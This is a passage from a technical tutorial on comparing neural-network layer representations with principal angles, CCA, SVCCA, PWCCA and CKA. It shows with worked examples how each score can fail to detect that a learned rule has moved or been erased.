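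Each of these summaries, or a close variant, is in use. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* used the smallest angle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* used the average cosine. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026), a study of unsafe content in image generators, used the mean angle. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) recommends the largest angle as a distance between subspaces of equal dimension because it gives the worst misalignment.

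The smallest and largest angles can be misleading when some of the directions are noise. If a researcher extracts a rule's stable plane together with eight noise directions, as in the earlier example with k = 10, the smallest angle between two checkpoints will be close to 0 and the largest close to 90 degrees, even though the rule has not moved. The smallest angle will also be close to 0 if the rule has kept one of its directions and lost the other, so a researcher cannot detect that loss from the smallest angle alone.

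Projection overlap has a useful interpretation. Let P_A = Q_AQ_Aᵀ be the projection onto A, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector in A and discards the rest. The sum of the squared cosines equals the trace of P_AP_B, an identity that *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* (2026) uses to relate distances to angles. For two k-dimensional subspaces,

projection overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/k = trace(P_AP_B)/k

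Deleting A from the layer would remove this share of the squared length of a vector in B, averaged over all directions in B. In the example, deleting the first rule's plane would remove an average of 62.5 per cent of the squared length of vectors in the second rule's plane.

That average can hide how the overlap is spread across directions. Two other planes, with both principal angles equal to 37.8 degrees, also have an overlap of 0.625. Deleting one of them would remove 62.5 per cent of the squared length of every vector in the other, leaving each vector at about 61 per cent of its original length. With angles of 0 and 60 degrees, deletion would leave the signal along the other basis vector at 87 per cent of its length but remove the signal along e₁ completely, so a later layer that uses that signal would receive none of it. Researchers should therefore report the individual angles, or plot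 them when k is too large to list them.

The Davis–Kahan bound on sampling error also gives a lower bound on projection overlap. Since sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ, the left side of the Davis–Kahan bound equals √(k(1 − overlap)), which Ye and Lim list as the chordal distance. In the earlier example, with k = 2, noise of 0.2 and a gap of 1.9, the bound guarantees an overlap of at least 0.956 between the true and estimated planes.

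### The chance level

Unrelated subspaces rarely have an overlap of exactly zero, so an overlap score needs a baseline. Suppose B is a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer, with all orientations equally likely. Then the projection of a unit vector onto B has the same expected squared length, c, for every unit vector.

To find c, we can project all d vectors of an orthonormal basis of the layer onto B. Their squared lengths after projection add up to the trace of P_B, which is k, so dc = k and c = k/d. The projection overlap is the average squared length of the k basis vectors of A after the same projection, so its expected value is also k/d. This holds for any fixed A, so only one of the subspaces has to be random.

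For two random planes in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and the two principal angles average about 88.4 and 89.5 degrees. Only about one random pair in a thousand would have an overlap above 0.0023. An observed overlap of 0.01 would therefore be strong evidence that the planes are not randomly oriented. But deleting one plane would remove only 1 per cent of the squared length of vectors in the other, which may be too small to matter.

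Large subspaces behave very differently:

| Dimension k of each subspace | Layer dimension d | Chance overlap k/d | Typical smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.0005 | 88° |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.004 | 83° |
| 410 | 4,096 | 0.10 | 53° |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.50 | About 0° |

When k is large, Aubrun's results imply that the smallest angle between two random k-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of about 2√(α(1 − α)), where α = k/d is at most one half. With α = 0.1, the cosine is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) points out that the smallest angle also varies little between random pairs when the dimensions are large. So at α = 0.1, chance would produce a smallest angle of about 53 degrees between two 410-dimensional subspaces, while the same angle between two planes in that space would be remarkable.

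Aubrun proved that the principal angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees as d grows with k = d/2. Their mean cosine is then about 0.64, which could easily be mistaken for substantial alignment. When k > d/2, any two k-dimensional subspaces share at least 2k − d dimensions.

Subspaces this large occur in practice. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, barely uses in mathematical reasoning, so that later training could use them without damaging that ability. At the input to the first layer's attention, they found 1,378 such directions out of 2,048. Any two subspaces of that size share at least 708 dimensions, and the chance overlap is 0.67. In a late layer, with 393 directions, the chance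 overlap is 0.19.

An overlap of 0.8 would therefore be much less impressive in the first layer than in the late one. One correction is to rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect overlap stays at 1:

(overlap − k/d)/(1 − k/d)

For an overlap of 0.8, this gives 0.39 in the first layer and 0.75 in the late one.

The formula k/d still assumes that random subspaces are equally likely to point in any direction in the layer. Real activity usually varies much more along some directions than others, and subspaces extracted from it tend to favour the same high-variance directions. If a layer of 4,096 dimensions had all its activity spread evenly over 40 dimensions, two random planes within those 40 would have an expected overlap of 2/40 = 0.05, about 100 times the chance level of 2/4,096 that the formula gives.

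In *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, Bonte and Vannitsem (2026) measured how much of the actual error in weather forecasts lay in the subspace spanned by the differences among 50 forecasts of the same weather. This subspace has 49 dimensions in a space of 129,600. For a random subspace of that size with no preferred directions, the cosine between the error and its projection would be only about 0.02. For their baseline, they instead built artificial forecasts with random patterns but the same distribution of variance over large and small spatial scales. At long forecast times, these reached a cosine of about 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for the real forecasts, so most of the apparent agreement came from the distribution of variance. A similar baseline for a neural network would use random directions with the same covariance as the layer's activity.

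Park and colleagues used real reference groups instead. They extracted a subspace for each of seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and harassment, from the text encoder of an image generator. They compared the angles between these subspaces with the angles between unrelated harmless categories and between related groups of dog breeds. The angles between unsafe categories were similar to those between unrelated harmless categories. An advantage of this comparison is that the same extraction method and text encoder produced all the subspaces, so their biases affect the reference groups too.

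### Unequal dimensions and containment

Two subspaces of dimensions k and l have only min(k, l) principal angles, so extra directions in the larger subspace add no angles. A line inside a plane has one principal angle, which is zero, and a projection overlap of 1, although the plane contains a direction that the line lacks. Ye and Lim accept a value of zero in this case for their main distance, which measures how far the smaller subspace is from the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one.

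Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. If one rule uses a single direction and another uses ten that include it, an overlap of 1 correctly indicates that deleting the larger subspace would also delete the smaller rule's direction. But deleting the single direction would remove, on average, only a tenth of the squared length of vectors in the larger subspace. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the larger dimension instead of the smaller one gives this fraction.

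Fang and colleagues compromise by dividing by √(kl). Their score for the single direction inside the ten-dimensional subspace would be 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so a low score could mean either that the subspaces are poorly aligned or that their dimensions differ. They used the score to test how many mathematical examples they needed, comparing the unused subspace estimated from smaller samples with the one estimated from 4,096 examples. The similarity largely levelled off beyond 512 examples in most layers.

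Principal angles can also be uninformative when one subspace contains the other. To test whether their subspaces had stabilised as the number of forecasts grew, Bonte and Vannitsem drew smaller sets from each set of 50. Apart from small differences in the average forecast, each smaller set's subspace lay inside the full set's, so every principal angle would have been zero however poor the smaller sample was. They therefore compared the four directions of greatest variance in each set and found that the angles had not yet converged.

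The chance level also changes when the subspaces have unequal dimensions. The expected sum of squared cosines is kl/d, so dividing by the smaller dimension gives an expected overlap of max(k, l)/d. For example, a single random direction has an expected overlap of 0.19 with a 393-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional layer.

### Scoring the moved and the erased rule

In the twelve-neuron layer, the rule's signal either moves from neuron 11 to neuron 12 or gives way to an unrelated signal. The scores depend on which subspaces a researcher compares:

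| Subspace compared with its early version | MOVED | ERASED |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's own direction | 90°, overlap 0 | No rule direction exists; an estimate is noise |
| All 11 active dimensions | Overlap 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | Overlap 1 |
| The ten directions of greatest variance | Overlap 1 | Overlap 1 |

The rule's direction turns from e₁₁ to e₁₂, a 90-degree change, so the angle detects the move. If the rule has disappeared, a method such as the difference of class means will still return a direction, because sampling noise keeps the difference from being exactly zero. This noise lies mostly along neurons 1 to 10, which have the most variance, so its angle with e₁₁ will usually be within about ten degrees of 90. The angle therefore cannot distinguish a rule that moved from one that vanished. With enough examples, split-half agreement can distinguish them, because two halves of the data would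 agree on the new direction of a moved rule but not on a direction made of noise.

Comparing whole layers gives a more misleading result. At the early checkpoint, the active subspace spans neurons 1 to 11. After the move, it spans neurons 1 to 10 and neuron 12, so ten principal angles are zero and one is 90 degrees. After the erasure, it again spans neurons 1 to 11, and all the angles are zero. The layer that has lost the rule therefore gets a perfect score, higher than that of the layer that still carries it.

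The value of 10/11 also looks much higher than it should. Any two 11-dimensional subspaces of a 12-dimensional space share at least ten dimensions, so 10/11 is the lowest possible overlap, and even random subspaces would average 11/12 ≈ 0.92. The largest angle, 90 degrees, clearly shows the move, but no summary of these angles can show the erasure, because the angles depend only on which directions are active, not on the signals those directions carry.

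Dropping the weakest directions hides both changes. Neurons 1 to 10 account for 99 per cent of the layer's variance at every checkpoint, so a researcher who keeps only that 99 per cent would compare the same ten-dimensional subspace each time.

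## Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, compares the signals that principal angles between rule subspaces don't measure. It finds patterns that two layers share across the examples, whichever neurons produce them.

### Principal angles in example space

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two centred activation matrices, X and Y, computed on the same n examples. X has p₁ neurons and Y has p₂, with p₁ ≤ p₂. A weighted sum of a layer's neurons, Xw for the first layer or Yv for the second, has one value per example. CCA finds the weights w and v that maximise the correlation between these two sums, and this maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats the search using only sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on.

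Let the columns of Q_X and Q_Y be orthonormal bases of the subspaces that the two layers' neurons span in example space. Any weighted sum of the first layer's neurons, rescaled to length 1, equals Q_X a for some unit vector a, and likewise Q_Y b for the second layer. Both are centred, so their correlation is their dot product,

aᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)b

Björck and Golub's method for principal angles maximises the same expression, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y and equal the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces of example space. *Limiting distribution of the sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors* (2021) also states this equivalence.

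As an example, here is the small two-neuron layer from the beginning, after centring, with an invented later version of it:

| Example | Early, neuron 1 | Early, neuron 2 | Later, neuron 1 | Later, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | −7 |
| C | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The early layer has the orthonormal basis (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The later layer has (½, ½, −½, −½) and (0.7, −0.7, −0.1, 0.1). The matrix of dot products between the bases has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6.

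Two summaries are common:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/p₁

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²)/p₁

In the example, they are 0.8 and 0.68. The mean squared version, which Klabunde and colleagues list as Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination, is the projection overlap computed in example space. Kornblith and colleagues show that if we rescale the first layer's signals to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, then predict them from the second layer by linear regression, mean squared CCA is the share of their variance that the regression explains.

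In the twelve-neuron layer, CCA correctly gives a higher similarity when the rule has moved than when it has disappeared. One neuron is always silent, so each version of the layer spans 11 dimensions of example space. If the rule has moved, the same 11 signals are still present and every correlation is 1. If the rule has disappeared, ten correlations are 1 and the last is 0, given enough examples, so both summaries equal 10/11 ≈ 0.91. The overlap of the active dimensions in neuron space was instead 10/11 when the rule had moved and 1 when it had disappeared.

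However, 0.91 is a high score for a layer that has lost the rule entirely. In a layer with 1,000 independent signals, losing one would lower the mean only to 0.999. The sorted correlations are more informative than their mean because they would include a value of 0, although they would not show that the missing signal is the rule.

### SVCCA step by step

CCA gives a direction along which activity barely varies the same weight as the strongest direction. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer A of 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, of 200 dimensions each. Both B and C contain all of A's signals. The other 150 directions are noise in B but useful signals in C. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 in both comparisons, even though A captures everything useful in B and only a quarter of what is useful in C. Their solution, SVCCA, adds a step before CCA:

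1. Apply singular value decomposition to each centred activation matrix, and keep the directions of greatest variance until they account for 99 per cent of the total.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

In the twelve-neuron layer, SVCCA's first step keeps only the signals of neurons 1 to 10, which account for 99.01 per cent of the variance. This step discards the rule's signal, so SVCCA gives a score of 1 whether the rule has moved or disappeared.

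The result depends on a margin of 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 examples and normally distributed signals, sampling error would push the top ten directions' share of the variance below 99 per cent in roughly a third of samples, and in those samples SVCCA would keep the rule's signal.

The result also depends on how the software defines the cutoff. The main text of the 2017 paper specifies 99 per cent of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values instead of their squares. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so the rule's signal counts for √0.1 ≈ 0.32 instead of 0.1. The top ten directions then make up 10/10.32 ≈ 97 per cent of the total, so SVCCA keeps all 11 and gives 10/11 for the erased rule, as CCA does. Anyone reporting an SVCCA score should therefore state the exact cutoff and how many directions it kept.

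No cutoff for how many directions to keep is safe in general. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) point out in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* that the directions with the most variance within one dataset need not be the ones that correlate with another. They simulated 30 samples from two 20-dimensional datasets with three correlated signals of variance 1.5. Each dataset also had two unrelated signals of variance 5. Keeping fewer than five directions lost some of the correlated signals and made the estimated correlations too low, while keeping more than five made them too high because CCA could find more chance correlations in the noise. They also proved that keeping more directions never lowers any individual correlation, although the average can fall as weaker correlations enter it.

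### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the hard cutoff with weights. Let h_i be the first layer's weighted sum in the i-th canonical pair, scaled to length 1, and let x_j be the activations of neuron j over the examples. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …)/(α₁ + α₂ + …), where α_i = |h_i·x₁| + |h_i·x₂| + …

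A canonical direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. The weights come from the first layer only, so swapping the layers can change the score.

Morcos and colleagues were motivated by a comparison of layers during training with their final state, in which many canonical correlations kept changing long after performance levelled off. They then compared an early checkpoint with one halfway through training, and followed the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon lost their correlation with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise. That is plausible for overall performance, but a rule that affects only a few inputs could change without visibly affecting average accuracy.

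In a simulation, two networks of 200 neurons shared some signals, and weaker, unrelated noise filled the remaining dimensions. As the share of noise dimensions grew, mean CCA increasingly underestimated the similarity of the signals. PWCCA hardly changed, and SVCCA fell between the two.

This robustness to weak noise also makes PWCCA insensitive to weak rules. In the twelve-neuron layer, if the canonical directions line up with the neurons, each of the ten unrelated signals has a weight proportional to 1 and the rule has a weight proportional to 0.32, so the score after erasure is 10/10.32 ≈ 0.97. Ten correlations are tied at 1, so CCA could equally well return other directions for them, which can raise the score to as much as 0.99.

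| Score against the early checkpoint | MOVED | ERASED |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean squared | 1 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of summed singular values | 1 | 0.91 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Definitions of PWCCA vary as well. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) define the weight as the sum of the absolute values of h_i over the examples, and attribute this version to the reference implementation by Morcos and colleagues. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in the original formula gives the share of the first layer's variance that linear regression on the second layer explains. That share is easier to interpret, and would be 10/10.1 ≈ 0.99 for the erased rule.

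### Which layers settle first

SVCCA became popular because it appeared to show that layers near the input reach their final state before later layers do. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared every layer at each saved checkpoint with every layer of the finished network. The layers settled in this order except for the very top ones.

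The SVCCA paper used this finding in a training method that freezes layers one after another from the bottom up. The method saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. This supports the finding independently of the SVCCA score, because freezing lower layers that still needed much training would probably have hurt the network's performance.

Another experiment tested whether the directions that SVCCA finds matter to the network. The researchers trained two networks from different random starting weights and used SVCCA to rank the directions they shared. They projected a layer's output onto the top few directions, discarded the rest and measured accuracy without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. It took far more neurons to match this accuracy when they were chosen at random or for having the highest activations.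 The experiment measured only average accuracy over ten classes and did not examine which rules the discarded directions carried.

Later studies only partly agree about the order in which layers settle. Morcos and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in recurrent language models, but the result changed noticeably when they used mean CCA instead of PWCCA. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that the first layer of a two-layer recurrent model settled slightly after the second. They suggest their much larger training set may explain the difference, since the model had seen a lot of text by the end of the first epoch.

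For the Pythia language models, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports that a 2024 study reproduced the bottom-up order using CKA. Using its own measure, which compares dictionaries fitted to each layer's activations, ITDA found that only the first two layers settled before the end of training. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after the initial phase, while the middle layers changed the most. Early stabilisation near the input therefore seems fairly general, but the remaining layers do not seem to settle in a strict order as consistently.

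### Following what a language model learns

Saphra and Lopez came closer to tracking individual rules. They trained a language model on English Wikipedia for 50 epochs. They also trained separate networks of a similar design, each to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic category, or its topic, meaning the article it came from. They then used SVCCA to compare the language model at each epoch with the finished version of each of these networks. They argued that if the language model represents parts of speech, its activity should resemble that of a network trained to predict them.

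The study used measured reference values instead of the theoretical range of 0 to 1. Two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached a similarity of at most about 0.64, which served as a realistic ceiling. The lower reference came from labelling networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Similarity to these networks was still above zero, probably because all the networks processed the same text.

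In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest for parts of speech, which the model appeared to learn early. Topic had the lowest similarity and took longest to stabilise. It scored below its shuffled-label reference, although it rose during training. Saphra and Lopez think the model first discarded the wider context needed to identify a topic and later learned to keep more of it.

The topic result also shows why these scores are hard to interpret as amounts of knowledge. A network trained on meaningless topic labels was more similar to the language model than a network trained on real labels was. The score depends on everything the two networks have in common, including how they process the input, and the rule of interest may account for only a small part of it.

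Saphra and Lopez also trained probes on the language model's activity at each epoch. The probes' results stayed fairly stable while the model improved, and the researchers concluded that probes were ineffective for studying learning. Alternatively, a probe may have been able to read the labels from the activity early on while the way the layer organised them kept changing, in which case probes and SVCCA could give different results and both be correct.

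### When there are as many neurons as examples

In wide layers, CCA runs into the limit that Kornblith and colleagues proved for any score s that is invariant to invertible maps. Let X and Y be two n-by-p activation matrices with p ≥ n, and suppose that both have rank n, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Let Z be any third representation. The proof takes four steps:

1. Add p − n rows to X to make a square, invertible matrix X′. This is always possible because the n existing rows are linearly independent. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
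2. Define A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
4. Since s is invariant to invertible maps, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

X and Y would have exactly the same similarity to Z even if X were a trained layer and Y pure noise. Each layer has enough neurons to span the whole of example space, so they all span the same subspace. Centring lowers the number of linearly independent neurons needed for this from n to n − 1, because each centred column sums to zero, which leaves only n − 1 dimensions to span.

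This can easily happen in a language model. Given one activation vector for each of 4,000 prompts, CCA would typically return a perfect match between any two layers of 4,096 neurons.

Some of the correlations become meaningless even earlier. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than n − 1 must intersect, so if each layer's neurons are linearly independent, at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data. Song and colleagues give the corresponding result for data without centring. The small example above had two neurons in each layer and four examples, so at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 correlation had to equal 1, and the first correlation of 1 was no evidence that the two layers shared anything.

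### The chance level

Unrelated layers can have high canonical correlations even when no correlation is guaranteed to be 1. CCA searches over all weighted sums of each layer's neurons, and with many neurons and few examples it will find some that correlate by chance.

The chance level of mean squared CCA follows from the result for random subspaces. There, the expected overlap was the larger of the two dimensions divided by the dimension of the whole space. Here the larger dimension is p₂, the width of the wider layer, and centred example space has n − 1 dimensions:

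expected mean squared CCA = p₂/(n − 1)

With 100 neurons and 501 examples, this is 100/500 = 0.2. In the small example, it is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, so the observed 0.68 was almost exactly the value expected by chance.

The formula does not require normally distributed activity. If a researcher shuffles the rows of Y so that they no longer match the rows of X, the average projection onto Y's subspace over all possible orders is symmetric across examples. This average must therefore be a multiple of the projection onto the whole centred space, which again gives p₂/(n − 1).

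The other summaries have higher chance levels. For two unrelated layers of 100 neurons each with normally distributed activity, the approximate values are:

| Examples | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 501 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| 1,001 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Five examples per neuron are therefore far too few for an uncorrected score. Song and colleagues simulated a pair of datasets with 20 dimensions each and three true correlations between them. Even with 200 samples, ten times the number of dimensions, they could not tell from the estimated correlations how many were real. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) shows that the estimated correlations of independent data do not approach zero when the numbers of examples and neurons grow in proportion, so collecting more data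 helps only if the number of examples grows faster. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, reducing the chance level of mean squared CCA to 0.01 would take about 410,000 examples.

Gröger and colleagues recommend estimating the chance level by shuffling the rows of one matrix at least 200 times and recomputing the score each time. If τ is the value that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated version of a score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 when s is below τ. When examples are related, such as words from one document, the shuffle needs to preserve their grouping. Calibration cannot help when the layers span the whole example space, because every shuffled score then equals the original.

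They also found that mean CCA between unrelated representations peaks when the width is close to the number of examples, n, and then falls as the layers get wider. At most n − 1 correlations can be non-zero, so dividing their sum by a growing number of neurons lowers the average without making the measure reliable again.

This problem affects SVCCA less because its chance level depends on the number of directions it keeps, which is often far smaller than the width. A cutoff that keeps fewer directions therefore lowers the chance level but raises the risk of discarding a weak rule. Kornblith and colleagues tried cutoffs from 50 to 99 per cent of the variance, and none let SVCCA match the corresponding layers of separately trained convolutional networks.

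### Architecture can matter more than the task

A score well above chance does not necessarily mean that two networks have learned the same rule. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks. The networks varied across four architectures and two activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its total input.

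In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The networks solved it in much the same way, with a stable state of activity for each of the eight possible memories and unstable states between them that routed the activity from one memory to another. The arrangement of these states looked very similar across architectures, but SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function.

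They also found that a trained and an untrained network of the same type were sometimes more similar than two trained networks of different types. A high SVCCA score between an early and a late checkpoint could likewise come largely from the architecture and the inputs, which training does not change. Comparing the late checkpoint with the untrained network as well would show how much of the similarity existed before the network learned any rule.

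## Centred kernel alignment and its failures

Canonical correlation gives weak and strong directions the same weight, and it becomes meaningless once a layer has as many neurons as there are examples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids both problems by comparing the layers' pairwise similarities between examples instead of their directions.

### From Gram matrices to a score

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two layers on the same n examples. The dot products between all pairs of examples form each layer's Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ for the first layer and L = YYᵀ for the second. For the small two-neuron layer and its later version, the entries are:

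| Pair of examples | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| A with itself, B with itself | 10 | 53 |
| C with itself, D with itself | 10 | 5 |
| A with B | 6 | −45 |
| A with C, B with D | −6 | −11 |
| A with D, B with C | −10 | 3 |
| C with D | 6 | 3 |

Now multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add the products, counting each pair of different examples twice because both orders appear in the matrix. The total is 800, which equals the trace of KL. Dividing it by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA normalises it:

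CKA(K, L) = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) tr(LL))

In the example, tr(KK) is 1,088 and tr(LL) is 10,256, so CKA is 800/3,340 ≈ 0.24. CKA is the cosine between the two Gram matrices when each is read as one long list of numbers. When the similarities are dot products, this is linear CKA, which statisticians have known since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that pairing neurons instead of examples gives the same total. The dot products between the two early neurons and the two later ones are 16, 16, 12 and −12, and their squares add up to 800. Pairing neurons takes less computation when there are many more examples than neurons.

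### How variance enters the score

The two layers of the example had canonical correlations of 1 and 0.6, so a CKA of 0.24 may seem surprisingly low. The singular value decomposition explains the difference. Let λᵢ be the squared singular values of X and uᵢ the corresponding patterns over the examples, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σλᵢ²) √(Σμⱼ²))

Each (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between a principal component of one layer and a principal component of the other. CKA weights it by λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two components' variances (up to a constant), whereas mean squared CCA weights all the squared correlations equally.

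In the early layer, the pattern that separates A and B from C and D has λ = 32, and the other pattern has λ = 8. The later layer contains the first pattern perfectly, but as its weaker direction, which has μ = 16, while the stronger direction has μ = 100. The perfect match contributes 32 × 16 = 512, and the partial match contributes 8 × 100 × 0.6² = 288. A score near 1 would require the strong directions of one layer to match those of the other.

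Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting with evidence that the strong directions are the ones networks share. In their last hidden layer, two image classifiers trained from different starting weights shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, one for each class of image, which consisted mainly of the strongest directions. They also used CKA to find a defect in a network eight times deeper than their standard one. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last, and probes confirmed that classification accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

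### Kernels and software

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. The usual alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian RBF kernel equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, which keeps the CKA score invariant to uniform scaling. With a small σ, only close neighbours have a similarity noticeably above zero, so the score reflects local structure. With a large σ, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²), and centring turns the squared distances into dot products, so the score approaches linear CKA.

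Linear and RBF kernels often give similar CKA results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models and found a high correlation, averaged over datasets, between linear CKA and CKA with a local RBF kernel. Most researchers therefore use the linear kernel.

The name "CKA" refers to several different scores. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found 12 versions in five software packages. The versions differ in the kernel, in how they estimate HSIC from a finite sample, and in whether they return the ratio or its arccosine, which is a proper distance. They gave widely varying scores for the same two datasets, and rescaling could not make them agree.

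### A rule with little variance

In the twelve-neuron layer, moving the rule is a rotation, so linear CKA is exactly 1. If an unrelated signal replaces the rule, the ten signals of variance 1 still match perfectly, but the rule's signal, with variance 0.1, no longer has a match. With enough examples,

CKA = (10 × 1²) / (10 × 1² + 0.1²) = 10/10.01 ≈ 0.999

A layer that has completely lost the rule has a CKA of 1.00 with its earlier version, to two decimal places, and a mean CCA of 0.91. The rule is one of the layer's 11 signals and accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, but it has only 0.1 per cent of the weight in CKA because the weights depend on squared variances. Losing the rule would lower CKA to 0.95 only if the rule had a variance of 0.73, or about 7 per cent of the layer's total.

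Variance in language models can be much more concentrated than this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2. Suppose one direction has half of a layer's variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. If unrelated signals replaced all 1,000, CKA would again be 0.999. CKA has the same weakness on trained networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that deleting low-variance components can clearly reduce a probe's accuracy while barely changing CKA.

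Balancing the examples can make CKA more sensitive to the erasure of a rule. Suppose the rule's signal is on for only 1 per cent of the examples, such as harmful requests in a sample of ordinary ones. A signal that is on for a fraction q of the examples has a variance proportional to q(1 − q), so using equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests would raise the rule's variance from 0.1 to about 2.5. If the other signals kept their variances, the CKA score for the erased rule would fall from 0.999 to 0.78.

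This makes the loss easy to detect, but only for a rule that the researcher already had in mind. The score would still not show which signal had disappeared. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses linear CKA to compare language models trained from different random seeds, includes a similar warning that high scores do not identify the features two models share.

Rescaling every direction to the same variance would also give the rule more weight, but it would turn CKA into a form of CCA and bring back CCA's problems in wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues describe a regularised form of CCA that can be tuned to any point between CCA and CKA. No setting gives a weak rule more weight without doing the same for weak noise, because the two have the same variance.

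### Too few examples

CKA remains defined when a layer has more neurons than there are examples, but it can still be badly inflated. Suppose two unrelated layers each have p neurons, and every activation is an independent, normally distributed number with variance 1. The chance level follows in three steps:

1. An example's dot product with itself is about p in both layers, so the n diagonal entries contribute about np² to tr(KL). The dot products between different examples are as often positive as negative, so their contributions roughly cancel.
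2. In tr(KK), the diagonal again contributes about np². The other n(n − 1) entries each have an average square of p, so they add about n²p. The total is np(n + p), and the same is true of tr(LL).
3. Dividing gives a chance CKA of np²/np(n + p) = p/(n + p).

With 4,096 neurons and 500 examples, this is 4,096/4,596 ≈ 0.89. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 405,000 examples.

Chance levels in real layers are usually lower because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one layer's examples:

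average CKA after shuffling = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1)

Here D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which measures a layer's effective number of dimensions. It equals 10 if the variance is split equally among ten directions, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. With 500 examples and participation ratios of 20, the chance level is 0.04. In the small example, the ratios are 1.47 and 1.31, so the chance level is 0.46. The observed 0.24 is therefore lower than the average for randomly paired examples.

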